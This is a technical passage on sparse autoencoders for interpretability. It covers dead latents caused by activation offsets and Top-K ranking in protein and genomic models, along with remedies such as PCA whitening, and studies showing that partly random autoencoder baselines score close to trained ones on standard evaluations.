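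Some missed tokens have causes other than absorption or ranking. The main latent for b misses many Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber-", but of 84 such verbs that the probe classified correctly, only one was absorbed. Zhang and colleagues attribute these misses to the language model, which encodes the first letter of these words weakly. The human label may also be the wrong standard. Only 5% of the combinations of autoencoder and letter had a latent that closely matched the letter. In the other combinations, the latent usually also responded to tokens with that letter as their second letter.

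### Latents outranked on every input

Ranking can also leave a latent permanently inactive, or "dead". *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that with identical Top-K settings, almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures.

The main cause is a large constant offset in the activations. If μ is the average activation and the biases start at zero, a latent with encoder weights u has the initial score

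u·h = u·μ + u·(h − μ).

The first term is the same for every input. If it is very negative, the score never becomes positive. If it is positive but much smaller than the same term for k other latents, those latents rank higher on every input.

Let γ be the length of μ divided by the typical size of the variation around it. When γ is large, the share of latents that are dead at the start, tested on 100,000 inputs, is approximately

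Φ(t − 4.26/γ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and t is the value above which a fraction k/d of that distribution lies, for a dictionary of d latents. With k = 64 and 8,192 latents, t is 2.42. A γ of 15 therefore gives 98% dead latents, which matches the measured share in layers of AlphaFold 3 and the protein model ESM3 with that offset.

Latents silenced by ranking recover fairly easily. In synthetic data with γ = 20, most revived within about 200,000 training steps as the winning latents weakened. Latents with permanently negative scores revived only as the bias learned the offset, a process still incomplete after two million steps.

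Subtracting the centre of the activations before training removes the offset. At the layers the study normally used, this nearly eliminated dead latents at the start of training for every model except the genomic model Evo1. In Evo1, 71% or 73% of latents were still dead at the start (the paper gives both figures), all because of ranking, and about 58% were still dead after training.

Four of Evo1's 4,096 principal components, the independent directions of variation in the data, contain 99% of the variance. A minority of latents aligned with these components have scores that vary widely, so they dominate the Top-K slots. In a two-dimensional example with k = 1, three latents point at 0, 60 and 90 degrees. The middle latent is selected on 12.5% of inputs when normally distributed activations vary equally in both dimensions, but on only 2.3% when the horizontal variation is ten times the vertical.

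The researchers tried several remedies on Evo1:

| Treatment of the activations | Dead latents at the start |
|---|---|
| none | 96% |
| subtract the centre | 73% |
| rescale each coordinate to equal variance | 49% |
| equalise variance across principal components | 0% |

The last treatment, PCA whitening, eliminated dead latents at the start in every model tested. It also changes the training objective, because errors in low-variance directions count as much as errors in the highest-variance ones. Active Subspace Initialization leaves the data unchanged and starts the latents in high-variance directions, but its benefit was unclear in the most extreme cases. An auxiliary loss for dead latents helped some models but didn't bring the share of dead latents below 75% in the worst cases.

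Preventing dead latents also helped the dictionary capture more concepts. On ESM3, a centred dictionary of 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, compared with 73 for an uncentred one of 8,192. Dead latents are mostly a problem in protein, genomic and vision models; the researchers trained autoencoders without them on every language model they tried.

### Scores from partly random autoencoders

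Standard evaluations might not reveal that an autoencoder has missed the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues, whose synthetic tests had found good reconstruction with poor recovery, tested this on real activations by restricting parts of the autoencoder to random values. They used three baselines:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random initial directions, while the encoder trains normally.
- A soft-frozen decoder can move, but each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
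- A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, while the thresholds and decoder train.

The baselines' main scores are close to those of fully trained autoencoders: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing, which tries to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

These headline figures take the best baseline for each test. The full results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B show that no single baseline matched the trained autoencoder on everything:

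| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The paper's statistical tests also favour training more than its headline suggests. Across two models and three layers, with three seeds per comparison, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

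The baselines are also only partly random. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn which inputs should activate each latent, so a latent may be interpretable even though its decoder direction is arbitrary. A soft-frozen direction can move until it has a cosine similarity of more than 0.6 with a true feature, compared with about 0.09 for the nearest random direction before training. The frozen encoder is the better test of whether activation patterns have to be learned, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

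Some of the close results come from causal editing on Llama 3 8B, where similar scores are weak evidence of either dictionary's quality. One frozen decoder explained none of the variance and performed at chance in probing, but still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained version.

Even with these caveats, the experiment undermines the common inference that an autoencoder's decoder directions must match the model's features if it scores well on interpretability, probing or editing. This also applies to Top-K autoencoders, whose frozen versions stayed competitive on Gemma too. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the evaluations rather than a rejection of sparse autoencoders. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and comparing the scores one by one.

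Agreement between training runs is a harder test for a random decoder to pass. Two frozen decoders with independent starting directions would agree only at chance level, far less than the Top-K runs that Song and colleagues compared on Pythia-160M. Training therefore finds directions that depend on the model's activations, though not necessarily the right ones.
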